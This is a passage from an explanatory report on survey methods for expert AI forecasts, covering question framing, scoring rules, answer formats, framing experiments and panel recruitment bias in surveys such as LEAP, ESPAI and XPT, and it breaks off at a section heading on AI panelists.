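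By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and the announcement. In the revised text, 23% is the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately but doesn't show which question respondents thought they were answering.

Researchers later surveyed economists and AI specialists about the same scenarios, but asked for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel. They reminded respondents to allow for both uncertainty about AI and disagreement among the experts. The AI specialists gave the rapid scenario 16% on average and the slow one 38%, compared with 23% and 28% in LEAP. The new wording may explain part of the difference, but these were different people answering later, and the researchers had shown them LEAP's preliminary averages.

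### Scoring forecasters against their peers

Organisers who use a vote in 2030 have to wait until then to score the forecasts, but reciprocal scoring avoids this wait. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose choosing forecasters with very good records, dividing them at random into two separate teams, and asking each team to predict the other's median forecast. The organisers can score these predictions within days, even if the question is about 2050 or has no checkable answer, such as which of several policies would most reduce a risk.

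The reasoning is that members of one team can't see the other team's discussion, so their best clue to its forecast is the evidence that both teams share. If that evidence will lead careful people on the other team to a certain number, a forecaster should give that number too. The scheme is related to a thought experiment by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which newspaper readers win a prize by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

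This method has the weakness that Keynes meant his contest to warn about. If both teams answer 50% to every question without reading it, each team predicts the other perfectly, and no member can improve their score by changing their answer alone. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, and honest effort is only one of several. Karger and colleagues therefore want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. Keeping the teams apart and choosing people who care about the answer should both help.

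The evidence for the method is encouraging but covers only short periods. Karger and colleagues cite their 2021 study, in which scores against the other team were highly correlated with accuracy on questions that had objective answers. Nobody has yet had time to test whether this holds over twenty years. Karger and colleagues treat peer scores as a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict real outcomes. They also suggest attaching a peer question to every long-range question with an objective answer, so that researchers can eventually compare the two scores.

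Reciprocal scoring can also penalise people for knowing something that their peers don't. In the invented figures for the scaling question, the laboratory group gave a qualifying system a 40% chance and the academics gave it 15%. Suppose a laboratory researcher who believes 40%, perhaps after seeing an unreleased model, has to predict the median of a team made up mostly of academics. If that median is 15%, reporting 40% would bring a penalty of (0.40 − 0.15)² = 0.0625, and reporting 15% would bring none. The researcher would score better by reporting 15%, and the organisers would never get the researcher's information. Random assignment reduces the problem by spreading people from the laboratories across both teams, but it doesn't help someone whose knowledge is unique.

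A forecast of a vote in 2030 is less exposed to this problem, because the researcher can expect the unreleased model's abilities to be public by then and the panel to vote accordingly. Organisers who care about inside knowledge therefore have a reason to keep the slower method.

Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is another way to reduce conformity. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The scoring favours answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, so a minority view can score well. For example, if 30% of a panel say that scaling is enough and the group had predicted 20%, those who gave that answer each earn a bonus of ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. The other 70% each lose about 0.13, because the group had predicted 80%. The proof that honest answers earn the highest expected score assumes a large panel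 whose members start from the same prior beliefs, and experts who disagree about AI may not meet that condition.

### Asking for the belief and the vote separately

Like Prelec's method, titotal's proposed repair for the LEAP question requires two answers from each person. Panelists would first state their own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress. They would then give the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who would choose a scenario if it happened. In 2030, the organisers could score the predictions about the panel's choices, and would also have the panelists' own probabilities, which policymakers want.

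The following two invented experts would look identical if the organisers asked only about the vote.

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Own belief that progress will be rapid | 23% | 60% |
| Share voting "rapid" if it is | 90% | 55% |
| Share voting "rapid" if it isn't | 20% | 8% |
| Expected share voting "rapid" | 36% | 36% |

The second expert thinks rapid progress is likely and expects many colleagues to deny it when it comes. An official should respond very differently to these two people, but can't tell them apart using only their vote forecasts. The extra answers also let organisers catch mistakes. If the first expert wrote 23% for the expected share as well, the organisers could point out that it doesn't fit the other three answers and ask which number is wrong.

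The organisers can't score a panelist's belief, so the panelist has less reason to think hard about it. The organisers could reward good written reasons, as Murphy and colleagues did for the question they left unscored. The extra questions also take time, and titotal suggests dropping one of the two about the panel if the survey becomes too complicated. The question about belief should stay, because the organisers can't work out what a panelist believes from a vote forecast alone.

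## Choosing the form of the answer and testing for framing effects

After settling what to ask, organisers must decide what form the answers will take. For the arrival of AGI, they can name a year and ask for the probability that it will have arrived by then, or name a probability and ask for the year. They can also ask for a range, offer a list of scenarios, or use odds instead of percentages. The format should not affect what an expert believes, but when organisers have compared formats, answers have sometimes differed more between formats than between experts.

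### Naming the year or naming the probability

The best-known comparison is ESPAI's random split between the first two formats. Half the respondents saw three future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the other half saw three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%. Each respondent kept the same format throughout the survey to avoid confusion.

The survey's main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 round, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point in 2057, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it in 2040. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Grace and colleagues report that asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, so the gap is probably not due to chance in one sample.

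The choice of format changed the forecast by 17 years. This is more than the change between the survey's 2022 and 2023 rounds, when the combined forecast moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, over a year of unusually fast progress that included the launch of ChatGPT.

The experiment doesn't show why the formats give different results, but there are some plausible reasons. Some experts may be reluctant to give a high probability to anything so strange, so they answer cautiously for each fixed year, which makes the 50% date later. Others may feel silly writing "150 years" and name nearer dates, which makes it earlier. The organisers' curve fitting may also contribute. If someone gives 10% for ten years ahead, 25% for twenty and 45% for fifty, the organisers have to estimate the 50% year from a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) fitted to those three answers. In the other format, the respondent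 names that year directly.

If a format distorts answers by about the same amount each time, organisers can still use it to measure change. In 2023, even the format that gave longer timelines produced a forecast of 34 years, less than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast, so respondents' timelines really had shortened. LEAP's organisers also measured change this way in spring 2026, when they repeated a question from their first wave about where AI will rank in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. Nate Silver's scale ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The scale may well bias answers towards certain levels, but it would have done so in both waves,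 so the rise is easier to trust than either level.

### All tasks or all occupations

The ESPAI organisers also asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for all tasks. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

Grace and colleagues call this surprising because the two events are so similar. An occupation is a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation, or nearly. The forecast dates for all tasks and all occupations should therefore be close, but the survey's respondents put the date for all occupations in the next century.

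The researchers don't know what explains the gap, and the two questions differed in more than one word:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. Someone who worries about a war or a collapse in research funding would give an earlier date with this assumption than without it.
- Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an existing job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just spent a minute on the hardest case may give a later date.
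- Respondents may not see an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A person could believe that a machine will manage each thing a surgeon does and still doubt that it could do the whole job.

Only the first two are faults of the questionnaire. The third would be a real difference of meaning, and both dates could then reflect what respondents believe. ESPAI can't separate their effects because the wording, the assumption and the warm-up questions all changed together. Organisers could separate them by varying each one independently, which would take eight versions of the question. With 800 respondents, only 100 would see each version, but every comparison would use all 800. To measure the effect of the warm-up questions, for example, the organisers would compare the 400 people who answered them with the 400 who didn't.

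The organisers also estimated dates in a third, indirect way, by asking respondents what fraction of the way to human level their field had come since they entered it, and extending that rate. For example, if a researcher has worked for ten years and thinks the field has covered a third of the distance in that time, the projection is another twenty years. The table compares the 2023 results, in years until the 50% point or, for the projection, until human level.

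| What the organisers asked for | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|
| All tasks, years for fixed probabilities | 17 |
| Progress so far in the respondent's own field | 19 |
| All tasks, both formats combined | 24 |
| All tasks, probabilities for fixed years | 34 |
| All occupations, both formats combined | 93 |

All these answers came from the same population of researchers in the same month. An official who saw only the first row would expect to deal with the consequences personally, while one who saw only the last row would expect them long after leaving office.

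### Percentages or odds

For very unlikely events, the answer scale can matter far more than this. Alongside the 2022 XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed people ten events with known odds, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

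This test changed two things at once, the scale and the examples, so it filled only two of the four cells in this table.

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | not tested |
| 1 in X | not tested | 1 in 15 million |

If respondents also gave tiny answers in percentages when shown the same ten examples, the examples would be the cause, and organisers could keep the percentage scale and choose the examples carefully. If respondents gave tiny answers in odds without seeing examples, the scale would be the cause.

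The scale alone may affect the answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive "a 5% chance" as less risky than "5 in every 100", so a person with a given level of worry might write a higher number as a percentage. But this seems unlikely to explain a factor of 750,000. Some readers also mistake a bigger denominator for a bigger chance, and think 1 in 700 is likelier than 1 in 500. Anyone who made that mistake while filling in "1 in X" would write a huge number to express a serious risk, and the organisers would record a negligible one.

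The result raises the question of whether the percentage scale also inflates the answers in surveys of AI researchers, whose median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI is usually 5%. The ESPAI organisers asked about this in three wordings, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* they call the finding robust because the medians were all 5% or 10%. But all three wordings asked for a percentage, so they don't test the effect of the scale. The medians are also slightly inconsistent. The 10% came from the question about human inability to control AI, which is only one of the ways "future AI advances" could cause extinction, while the broader question got 5%. Since the organisers assigned the wordings at random, the narrower risk should not have come out higher. If most people answer in round numbers, though, a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

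AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that researchers who write 5% don't mean one in a million:

- A person whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to write a whole number, would write 0 or 1.
- Many respondents gave much higher figures than 5%. If 5% really meant a tiny number, it isn't clear what the people who wrote 10% or 50% meant.
- Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher figures. If coming across other rare events made people lower their estimates, these researchers should have lowered theirs.

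The first two are fairly convincing about the median, though a person with no clear view might also use 5% to mean "unlikely but worth mentioning". The last is weaker, because people who worry about AI have more reason to think about it and may have started with higher estimates. AI Impacts also points out that the effect has been seen only once, as far as it knows, and that nobody has shown that the odds answers are more reliable.

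An employee of the institute, replying to a reader of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, said that the size of the effect surprised the team, who had thought about framing in general but not much about this kind. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since the specialists already had well-considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is reasonable, but a much smaller effect would still matter. If asking for odds lowered the specialists' estimates by a factor of only 100, their median of 3% for extinction caused by AI would become 0.03%.

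Two years after the tournament, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, still said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He thought the published figures could be too high or too low, but considered it important to record them and compare the groups.

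*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) explains that people mostly ignore very unlikely events but overestimate their probability when asked to consider one. The institute planned to test whether good forecasters could give tiny probabilities that don't contradict each other, and whether they could judge them accurately in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true chances. It was also trying out asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than, for example, that of being struck by lightning.

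Stan Pinsent, a reader of the plan, proposed asking people first to pick a tenfold band, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then to narrow it down. Another reader, Vasco Grilo, thought some of the inflation might come from forecasters picturing a less severe catastrophe. The tournament's extinction questions required the world population to fall to about 5,000, a loss of 99.99994%, but he guessed that many forecasters were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive. If so, some of their estimates were reasonable for those smaller losses.

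The scaling question is less exposed to these effects because its invented answers run from 6% to 40%, a range where percentages are easy to use. Organisers who expect answers below 1% should probably collect and publish both percentages and odds.

### Scenarios that suggest an answer

A list of scenarios can also influence the answer, because respondents may take it as a sign of what the organisers consider normal. Yarrow Bouchard made this complaint about LEAP's three scenarios for 2030. The slowest one available already has AI that can write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and resolve most customer complaints. It also has household robots in some modern homes that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Bouchard pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect such robots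 until mid-2032.

One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Some panelists had the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already come true. Murphy and colleagues describe it as progress that levels off near current capabilities. The team had tried a version with a section on what AI can already do, but every addition makes the survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers.

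The "best match" rule assigns every possible world to some scenario, but the format can still distort people's answers. Someone who expects almost no progress has to give a high probability to a "slow" scenario whose description they find far-fetched, and may hesitate to do so. Others may spread their probabilities evenly over whatever options they see, starting with about a third for each of three scenarios.

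Organisers could test for this by giving half the panel a fourth scenario, "no significant progress since 2025". In the original version, the average expert gave 28% to the slow scenario. If the experts have firm views, the two slowest scenarios in the longer version should also add up to about 28%, because the new option only splits the slow scenario in two. If they add up to 45%, the list of options is affecting the forecasts. The same author said in late 2025 that LEAP includes tests of framing and would share the results. The institute's summary of the spring 2026 wave includes the repeated Richter-scale question but no such test.

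### Ranges and quantiles

When the answer is a quantity, like a date or a benchmark score, organisers can ask experts for the probability that it falls in each of several set ranges, or for quantiles. A quantile is the value that the outcome has a given chance of falling below, so the median is the 50% quantile. LEAP's organisers usually ask for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. If an expert is well calibrated, about half of the outcomes should fall between their 25% and 75% quantiles.

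The best evidence on this choice comes from Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. They gave 1,147 people short sets of questions about measurable quantities, such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate on a given day. In one format, people divided 100% between five preset ranges. In the other, they gave five quantiles, from 5% to 95%. Everyone answered the same two sets in the first and last forecasting surveys, with the formats swapped between surveys.

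People's accuracy was much more stable with quantiles than with ranges. The correlation between a person's scores in the two surveys was 0.58 with quantiles and 0.26 with ranges. Scores from the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in people's accuracy in those two surveys with quantiles, and 17% with ranges. Simulations suggested that this is partly because a poor forecaster who puts all their probability on an extreme range can get a perfect score by luck when the outcome is far from what anyone expected.

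This is evidence about reliability, not accuracy, since answers can be consistent and still wrong. Quantiles resemble the ESPAI format in which people name years for fixed probabilities, so the study gives some reason to prefer the 2040 figure to 2057, but not a strong one. The participants were members of the public forecasting short-range quantities, and nobody yet knows whether they would be as consistent about events decades away. Quantiles also confused some people, and a few gave impossible answers, with values that fell as the probability rose or that rose and then fell.

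Ready-made ranges may also act as hints. An expert who sees "before 2030", "2030 to 2035" and "after 2035" may infer that the organisers expect something in the middle. Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, propose asking for several single-number predictions, with payments that fall linearly as the error grows. Respondents never see a range or state a probability.

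A single date can reveal a chosen quantile of a forecaster's beliefs if the penalties for early and late dates differ. Suppose a forecaster loses 3 points for each year their date is too early and 1 point for each year it is too late. Let *F* be their probability that the event will have happened by the date they give. Moving the date one year later removes 3 penalty points if the event is still to come and adds 1 if it has already happened, so the move is worthwhile when 3(1 − *F*) > *F*, or *F* < 0.75. The forecaster therefore does best by naming the date by which they think the event has a 75% chance of having happened. Reversing the penalties gives the 25% date. For AI dates decades away, however, the forecaster has to believe that someone will still be there to apply the penalties.

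Experts asked for a range that is 90% certain to contain the truth tend to give one that is much too narrow. The four-step question is a common remedy. The organisers ask for:

1. the lowest plausible value;
2. the highest plausible value;
3. the best estimate;
4. how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest.

The expert gives a range first and then chooses a confidence level for it, instead of fitting the range to a preset level. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues reported in 2010 that experts were less overconfident with this format than when the level was preset.

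The organisers then have to convert every range to the same confidence level, usually by scaling it in proportion. For example, suppose an expert gives a best estimate of 2040 and is 60% confident that the true date falls between 2032 and 2055. To get an 80% range, the organisers multiply each end's distance from the best estimate by 80/60. The lower end moves from 8 years before 2040 to about 11 years before, in 2029, and the upper end moves from 15 years after to 20 years after, in 2060. The method is crude. If the same expert had been only 40% confident, the lower end would have moved to 2024, which is already in the past.

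### Baselines, pretests and consistency checks

LEAP's organisers show panelists historical figures next to many questions, so that a person who doesn't know the current level doesn't have to guess it. But a wrong baseline may mislead everyone in the same direction. When panelists forecast how many US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the questionnaire gave 2% as the recent level. The researchers behind that figure later revised it to a range whose midpoint is 4.1%. The median forecast was 18%. How much the error matters depends on how people reached their answers:

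- If they thought "nine times the current level", the right baseline would have led them to about 37%.
- If they added 16 points to it, they would have said about 20%.
- If they had 18% in mind from the start, nothing would have changed.

Murphy and colleagues report the error, but we can't tell from the forecasts alone which of these happened. They could have tested this by having a random half of the panel answer without the baseline. They don't report such a comparison, so the case for baselines is mostly common sense.

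Pretesting takes little effort and catches other faults. AI Impacts asked test respondents to take the ESPAI survey while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant and how they were reaching an answer. This can reveal, for example, that people read "feasible" as "in common use". It also shows whether they can use the answer format. In a Dutch medical project described in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), specialists had to mark probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They disliked having so few reference points and seemed to space their marks to look neat. Asking them to picture a hundred patients failed because the cancer in question was rare, and asking them to choose between lotteries took far too long. A few trial sessions should reveal problems like these before the organisers exhaust the experts' patience.

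AI Impacts tested its questions by talking to individuals, but its survey still found a gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations. These conversations can show that people misunderstand a question, but detecting whether the wording changes the answers of people who do understand it requires giving different versions to two groups.

Survey software can check each person's answers for consistency, rejecting quantiles in the wrong order or a lower probability of an event by 2035 than by 2030. Pinsent suggested also showing people what their answers imply. Someone who gives a 1% risk from all biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics would see that natural pandemics make up 80% of the biological risk, and could then change either number. These checks remove contradictions, but consistent answers can still be badly wrong, and people may revise an answer only because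 the new one is easier to explain.

### Running one question in two formats

Random assignment is the only one of these tools that measures a framing effect, and it takes almost no extra effort. Organisers could apply it to Part A of the scaling question, on whether a qualifying system will exist by the end of 2030, as follows.

1. **Fix the comparison first.** Before anyone answers, the organisers write down the figure they will compare, here the average probability of a qualifying system by 31 December 2030.
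2. **Split each group separately.** They divide the 80 laboratory experts at random into two halves of 40, and the 120 academics into two halves of 60.
3. **Ask in two formats.** One half of each group gives the probability by the end of 2030, 2035 and 2050. The other half gives the year by which the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%.
4. **Convert the answers.** An expert who gives 10% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2036 has gained 40 points over eight years, so a straight line between the two gives 20% by the end of 2030. The organisers use the same rule for everyone.
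5. **Compare the halves,** and work out how large a gap chance alone could produce.
6. **Let people respond.** After recording the first answers, the organisers show each expert their own forecast in the other format, ask whether they accept it, and record any change separately.

Suppose the first answers came out like this. All the numbers are invented.

| | Probabilities for fixed years | Years for fixed probabilities | Gap |
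|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory group | 35% | 45% | 10 points |
| Academic group | 11% | 19% | 8 points |

If individual answers have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of about 20 points, the standard error of a gap between two halves of size *n* is 20 × √(2/*n*). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap larger than twice the standard error. For the laboratories the standard error is 4.5 points, so this limit is about 9 points, and for the academics the limit is about 7. Both gaps are slightly larger than their limits, so the format probably matters. With only 20 people in each half, the limit would be nearly 13 points, and the organisers couldn't have told whether the format mattered. Halving the limit takes four times as many people, which is a good reason for a small panel to test only one or two formats.

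The disagreement between the groups is about the same in both formats, at 24 points in one and 26 in the other. If the organisers had given laboratory staff only the second format and academics only the first, they would have found a gap of 34 points. With the formats swapped, the gap would have been 16. Separate surveys of the two groups can easily go wrong in this way, and nobody comparing the two reports would be able to tell.

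The report should give both figures for each group (for example, "academics gave 11% or 19%, depending on the format"), along with the size of each half and the exact question wording. Organisers who need one number have to merge the two figures, but they should still publish the gap. If an official would start preparing at 15%, the academics' answers don't settle whether to start, and a merged figure of 15% would hide that.

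To find out which half is closer to the truth, organisers can use the same split on questions that close soon. In spring 2026, for instance, LEAP's median expert predicted that a model would manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. If half the panel had given quantiles and the other half had given probabilities for set task lengths, the organisers could compare the accuracy of the two formats within months.

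## Choosing the panel: lab staff, academics, forecasters and AI systems

Who answers a question also affects the forecast. Organisers start with a target population, such as everyone who knows a lot about AI progress. Nobody has a list of those people, so the organisers make one, called the sampling frame, and invite people from it. Anyone missing from the frame cannot join the panel.

Most people invited to join the panel decline. If those who accept hold different views from those who don't, the survey has non-response bias. Suppose 1,000 people are invited and half of them expect AGI by 2040. If 10% of that half reply but only 5% of the other half do, the panel will have 50 people who expect AGI by 2040 and 25 who don't, and a reader would think that two-thirds of the field held this view. A low response rate doesn't cause this bias by itself. If 7.5% of each half had replied, the overall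 response rate would have been the same and the panel would have been evenly split.

### How the surveys recruited

ESPAI has the simplest sampling frame. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published in any of six leading AI venues. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so people who worry about AI had no special reason to accept. By the organisers' count, 15% took part, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last page.

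LEAP's organisers built separate lists for four fields. They took computer scientists from citation rankings and top-rated conference papers, and industry staff from the contributors to leading models and from well-funded companies. Invitees could also recommend colleagues who met a minimum standard, such as 1,000 academic citations.

| Field | People in LEAP's full frame | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
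| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

People in industry were the hardest to recruit, although they are the most likely to have seen unreleased models. Murphy and colleagues later re-sorted the panel by current employer, because some people chosen for their academic papers now work at companies. By that count, 76 of the 339 experts work in industry.

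A longer questionnaire probably puts more people off. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked for about eight hours' work at $100 an hour, and 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted (3%) finished. ESPAI took about 15 minutes. LEAP's surveys take the median expert 44 minutes each and pay $2,000 for a full year. These surveys also invited different people, so length may not explain all of the difference in response. The economists who completed the eight-hour survey were younger, more often European and less often highly cited than those on the contact list. Only two of the final 69 came from the survey's group of famous economists, such as Nobel prize winners.

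According to AAAI, 67% of the respondents to its 2025 survey were academics and 19% worked for companies. Whether this mix affected the well-known finding that 76% thought scaling was unlikely to be enough depends on how much the two groups disagreed. As an invented example, if 59% of the corporate respondents and 80% of everyone else held that view, the total would be the published 76%. With the same opinions in each group, the total would have been about 70% if half the respondents had worked for companies.

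### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Organisers can check for response bias by comparing the people who replied with the people they invited. AI Impacts looked up those who hadn't replied and found that women were about two-thirds as likely as the average invitee to take part. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely, and those of them who replied expected human-level AI earlier than other respondents did. If they had replied at the average rate, the survey would have found slightly earlier dates.

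AI Impacts also tested whether researchers worried about extinction were overrepresented in the survey. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents. AI Impacts was defending its own survey, but the test is a good one, because people who had hardly thought about the subject are unlikely to have joined to promote a view of it. The test doesn't show whether other people, such as busy engineers at the leading laboratories, chose not to take part.

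Murphy and colleagues report that staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited to LEAP but 8% of the respondents, so they were about 40% as likely to take part as other invitees. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the invitees and 28% of the respondents, so they were more than twice as likely as other invitees to take part.

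The organisers corrected for this by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. A computer adjusts each respondent's weight until the weighted panel matches the invited group on one characteristic, such as age. It then does the same for the next characteristic, and repeats the cycle until the panel roughly matches on all of them. If the organisers had adjusted only for the share of laboratory staff, each staff member's answers would have counted 18/8 = 2.25 times, and everyone else's 82/92, or about 0.89 times.

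The weights made little difference to LEAP's forecasts. In each of the first three waves the median shift was zero, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations. But reweighting rests on the assumption that the laboratory staff who replied think like those who didn't. Suppose the laboratory staff on the invitation list give rapid progress an average chance of 50%, and everyone else gives it 20%. If the most optimistic staff are too busy to reply, those who do reply might average only 30%.

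| | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Everyone invited | 25.4% |
| Respondents, unweighted | 20.8% |
| Respondents, reweighted | 21.8% |

Reweighting closes only one point of the 4.6-point gap because it gives more weight to the wrong laboratory staff. It also can't add people who were never in the sampling frame. ESPAI's frame, for example, consists of published authors, so it leaves out engineers whose employers keep their work secret.

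Reweighting is also less reliable in small groups, where a few people with large weights can decide the result. Karger and colleagues reweighted their 69 economists but not their 27 industry staff or 25 policy researchers.

### What each group knows and what it stands to gain

Lab staff know about models that the public hasn't seen. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model more than doubled METR's record for software tasks while LEAP was asking panelists to forecast the record for the end of the year. Anyone at Anthropic who had used Mythos presumably expected the jump and would have had an advantage, but everyone else caught up less than three weeks after the survey opened. Insiders' advantage is therefore likely to be largest for questions about the next few months. It probably shrinks for a question about 2030, although insiders may also know which lines of research have failed, and that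 can stay secret for longer.

Lab staff often can't explain their forecasts because their contracts forbid them to discuss unreleased work. Many also own shares in their employer, which may bias their forecasts in a direction that depends on the question. A company that wants investors gains if people expect powerful AI soon, but it also gains if regulators think its systems are safe. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report based on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that developers have strong commercial reasons to play down the risks of their own systems. Murphy and colleagues suggest that financial incentives may distort what company leaders say about progress. Both suspicions are reasonable, but neither team measured the effect.

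Academics are more independent of the companies, and they can give their reasons in full. They see less of the newest systems, and few have the computing power to train one. They can have interests of their own, such as company grants or a career spent on methods that scaling would make obsolete. The groups also overlap. LEAP's industry panelists have a median of 9,100 academic citations, compared with 7,100 for its computer scientists, and some were professors until recently.

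Superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities, and those on LEAP spend a median of 90 minutes on each survey, twice as long as the experts. They also write longer explanations, with 47% running to more than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts' explanations. But they know less about the subject. Participants in the workshop thought superforecasters could compete with specialists on some estimates, but questioned whether this would hold for technical ones, such as how much a given model helps with one step of a cyberattack. They also said that very few people know both a risk area, such as biological weapons, and how AI systems work in practice.

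Superforecasters have a reputation for expecting less from AI than experts do, and the results of LEAP's first waves partly support it. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% of the forecasts and more in 4%, with no significant difference in the rest. For example, the median superforecaster expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert expected 20%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of new drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. By spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both AGI and eight-hour software tasks. Adding superforecasters to a panel may therefore not give it a more cautious view.

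### How far the groups disagree

If inside knowledge or money strongly affected forecasts, industry staff should answer differently from academics. LEAP's first three waves contain 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly means more or less AI progress. Comparing each pair of LEAP's four fields on every forecast gives 408 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 32 of them (7.8%), compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

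Murphy and colleagues regard 32 significant results in 408 tests as similar to chance and conclude that there are no systematic differences between the fields. If the tests were independent, chance would usually produce fewer than 32. But the tests overlap heavily, because many compare the same people on the same question for different years, so one real or accidental difference can appear several times.

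The comparison could also miss moderate differences. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the previous section's example, two groups of 76 have to differ by about 6 or 7 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry panelists work for the leading laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia). Comparing those 20 with the computer scientists would reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more.

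Other surveys had similar results. AI Impacts found that researchers in industry and in universities both gave a median chance of at least 5% to extinction or a similar disaster. Karger and colleagues also found that differences between groups were small compared with differences within them. On average, economists gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14.0% chance and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. The groups differed more about the consequences. Assuming rapid progress, the median AI specialist in industry or policy expected the US economy to grow by 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, while the median economist expected 3.5%.

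The invented figures for the scaling question, 40% from lab staff and 15% from academics, are therefore further apart than we would expect from these surveys. The gap is more like the one between LEAP's panel and the people who run the companies.

### Why the laboratory leaders stand apart

If industry panelists mostly agree with academics, it is strange that industry leaders do not. Part of the difference comes from how people have reported the leaders' views. Murphy and colleagues say the leaders' predictions range from 2026 to 2029, but their own list includes Demis Hassabis, who said in August 2025 that AGI was maybe five to ten years away, possibly at the lower end of that range, which means 2030 at the earliest. Elon Musk, on the same list, put the chance that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. The leaders disagree with one another, and the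 most dramatic statements get the most attention. Murphy and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't compare the leaders' claims directly with LEAP's questions.

The rest of the gap could have several causes:

- **Selection.** People who expect AGI soon are more likely to found a company to build it, and to stay at the top of one. Their belief may be sincere and still tell us little, because someone who expected AGI in 2060 would probably not have the job.
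- **Audience.** Leaders speak in public to investors, recruits and governments. A panelist's single answer in a survey has almost no effect on the value of a company, so even an employee with shares has little to gain by exaggerating.
- **Missing staff.** The laboratory employees who agree with their leaders may be the ones who didn't answer LEAP's invitation.
- **Inside knowledge.** The leaders may know something that outsiders don't. But many of their staff work with the same models, so this should also show up in the staff's answers.

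Nobody has collected the data that would separate these explanations. Organisers could start by asking leaders and staff the same question in the same format, and promising not to publish names. If the leaders gave much later dates in private than in public, the audience would be the main cause. If their private answers matched their public ones, and senior researchers at the same companies agreed with them, selection or inside knowledge would be more likely. Organisers could also ask people whether they own shares in an AI company, then compare shareholders with colleagues who do the same work and own none.

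### AI systems as panelists

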